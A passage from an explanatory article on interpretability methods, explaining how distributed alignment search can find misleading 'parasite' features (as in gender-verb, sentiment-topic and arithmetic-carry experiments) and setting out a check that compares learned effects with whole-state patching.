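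$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}} \;<\; \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}}.$$

Here $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ is the smallest distance of either group from zero along the separating direction (9 in the example), and $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the spread within a group (2). Along the steering direction, $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ is the threshold (1), $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the largest distance of any state from zero (3), and $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance of any state from the threshold (1). The two directions must not be parallel.

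The theorem's guarantee of a match on every pair also requires that the model already gives the algorithm's answers without an intervention, because exchanging a state with itself changes nothing. The gender example doesn't meet this condition. Exchanging the states of two sentences about women leaves the verb singular, whereas the false algorithm predicts a plural. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained same-gender exchanges in the experiment to leave the verb unchanged.

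The exchange between genders still worked with maps only slightly more flexible than those of DAS. These maps rotate the whole state, then apply a linear map to two coordinates. At the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the exchange multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 with these maps, compared with about 8 with a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12, so ordinary DAS can also find parasite features. Sutter and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for rotations too, under stricter conditions.

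In another experiment, the map used a sentence's topic, food or entertainment, to change whether Llama-3.1-8B called its sentiment positive or negative. On new sentences, exchanging hidden states between topics multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 37, although the adjectives that expressed the sentiment stayed the same.

### Carrying the one

The danger is greater when the algorithm is plausible, unlike one in which a verb agrees with the gender of its subject. For example, in $27 + 64 = 91$, the last digits add up to more than 9, so we carry one to the tens, whereas in $18 + 11 = 29$ we don't. If a model stores the carry as a separate variable, then copying its value from the second addition into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. An interpretability benchmark included this variable as a plausible hypothesis, but rotations failed to find it in Llama-3.1-8B.

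With the slightly more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues could make the predicted changes at layer 20 with high accuracy. They then used the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by a number $n$ from 1 to 9 instead of 10, and this worked at least 96.6% of the time for every $n$. The map's success with 10 is therefore not good evidence that the carry changes the answer by 10 in the model itself.

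They also removed the two dimensions that the map uses. Accuracy on ordinary additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. In randomly drawn two-digit additions, 45% need a carry, so losing the carry should lower accuracy much more. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that later layers may compensate for a removal, so the ablation alone doesn't prove that the model doesn't use these dimensions. Together with the results for other values of $n$, though, it makes a parasite feature the best explanation. The model may still represent the carry elsewhere or nonlinearly.

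The geometry also supports this explanation. Moving states within the two dimensions showed that the direction separating sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, where the model does use the subject's number, the two directions were not perpendicular, and singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce the matching verbs.

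### Copying the whole state for comparison

Copying the whole MLP block in GPT-2 showed that something was wrong with the direction DAS had learned there. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes this comparison as a general reference. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect can't come from a training objective.

To see how a part can have a larger effect than the whole, let $\Delta = h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}$ and let $g$ be the gradient of the output. To first order, an exchange along $d$ changes the output by $(g^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$. For perpendicular directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$ of length 1 that span the whole space,

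$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (g^\top d_i)(d_i^\top \Delta) = g^\top \Delta,$$

so the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can exceed the whole only if the remaining parts together push the output the other way. In the three-unit network, exchanging along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ raises the output by 2, exchanging along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ lowers it by 2, and exchanging along $(0, 0, 1)$ does nothing. The sum is zero, which is also the effect of copying the whole state.

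For a single pair, the largest first-order effect that any one direction can have is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(g^\top \Delta + \lVert g\rVert\, \lVert \Delta\rVert\big),$$

and the best direction lies halfway between $g$ and $\Delta$. In the example, this gives 2.83. If training rewards a larger effect, it will favour such a direction, whether or not it isolates a concept.

Over many pairs with the same gradient direction, exchanging along either the average change of the state or the gradient has the same first-order effect as copying the whole state. Only a mixture of the two directions has a larger effect, which is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\cos\theta)$ times that of the whole state, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last hidden state in tasks with two possible answers, which allows an effect about 3.3 times as large as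 that of the whole state.

The tests covered 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Effects are measured relative to the total effect, which is the change in the log-odds of the source's answer over the base's answer when the whole input changes from the base to the source. Copying the last hidden state always gives exactly this effect. DAS with the usual cross-entropy loss exceeded it in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. DAS trained from the same starting points, but with a squared-error loss that targets the total effect, typically came within about 3% of it, so the excess comes mostly from the training objective.

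Inside the network, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region tested in six smaller models. Freezing the model's attention, which fixes how much each token draws on the others, removed 58% of DAS's summed excess over whole-state patching. So the learned directions often work by making later tokens attend more to the edited one, which copying the whole state does much less.

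### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect in three steps:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same site, either alone or as an addition to copying one other region of the same layer, whichever is larger. Give a confidence interval.
2. Divide the learned effect by this effect. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the learned direction and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
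3. If the learned direction has an effect but copying the whole state has none, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

In every case, they also measure the learned effect with attention frozen. The table gives some of their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, as multiples of the total effect. The first three rows come from the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", followed by a request for a conclusion. The last row comes from another sentence, ending in "I felt very".

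| Site | Learned direction | Whole state | Learned direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Last hidden state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | 0.43 |

"Cherished" at layer 10 seems more important than "sweet" at layer 8 when judged by the learned effects, but less important when judged by the whole-state effects. At "very", the learned direction has an effect even though the site contributes nothing measurable in this comparison.

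On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by the size of their effects, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Even patching the GPT-2 direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a slightly larger effect than patching the whole hidden state (140.7% against 123.6%). The direction isn't necessarily bad, but the additional effect isn't evidence in its favour.

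The whole state is a fair reference only if the two inputs differ only in the concept. Consider a network with two units, $i + j$ and $k$, that adds them to get its output. With the same base and source as before, exchanging the first unit changes the output from 9 to 13, while copying both leaves it at 9 because the source's smaller $k$ cancels its larger $i + j$. Exchanging one unit therefore has a larger effect than copying the whole state, even though the network really does use $i + j$. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked for this problem in tasks about singular and plural subjects. When they kept the same noun and changed only whether it was singular or plural, DAS exceeded the total effect by about as much as before.

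The check can also miss a misleading direction whose effect is no larger than it should be. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, the illusory direction changes the output from 1 to 5, exactly as copying the whole state does. But the check should expose the false rule about gender and verbs, because replacing "man" with "woman" in the input has almost no effect on whether the verb is singular or plural. It can't settle the carry example, because copying the whole state from $18 + 11$ would also copy the digits of that sum. A more useful test for the carry is to train the same kind of map on rules that the model certainly doesn't follow, as Sutter and colleagues did with the numbers from 1 to 9, and see whether the plausible rule fits any better.
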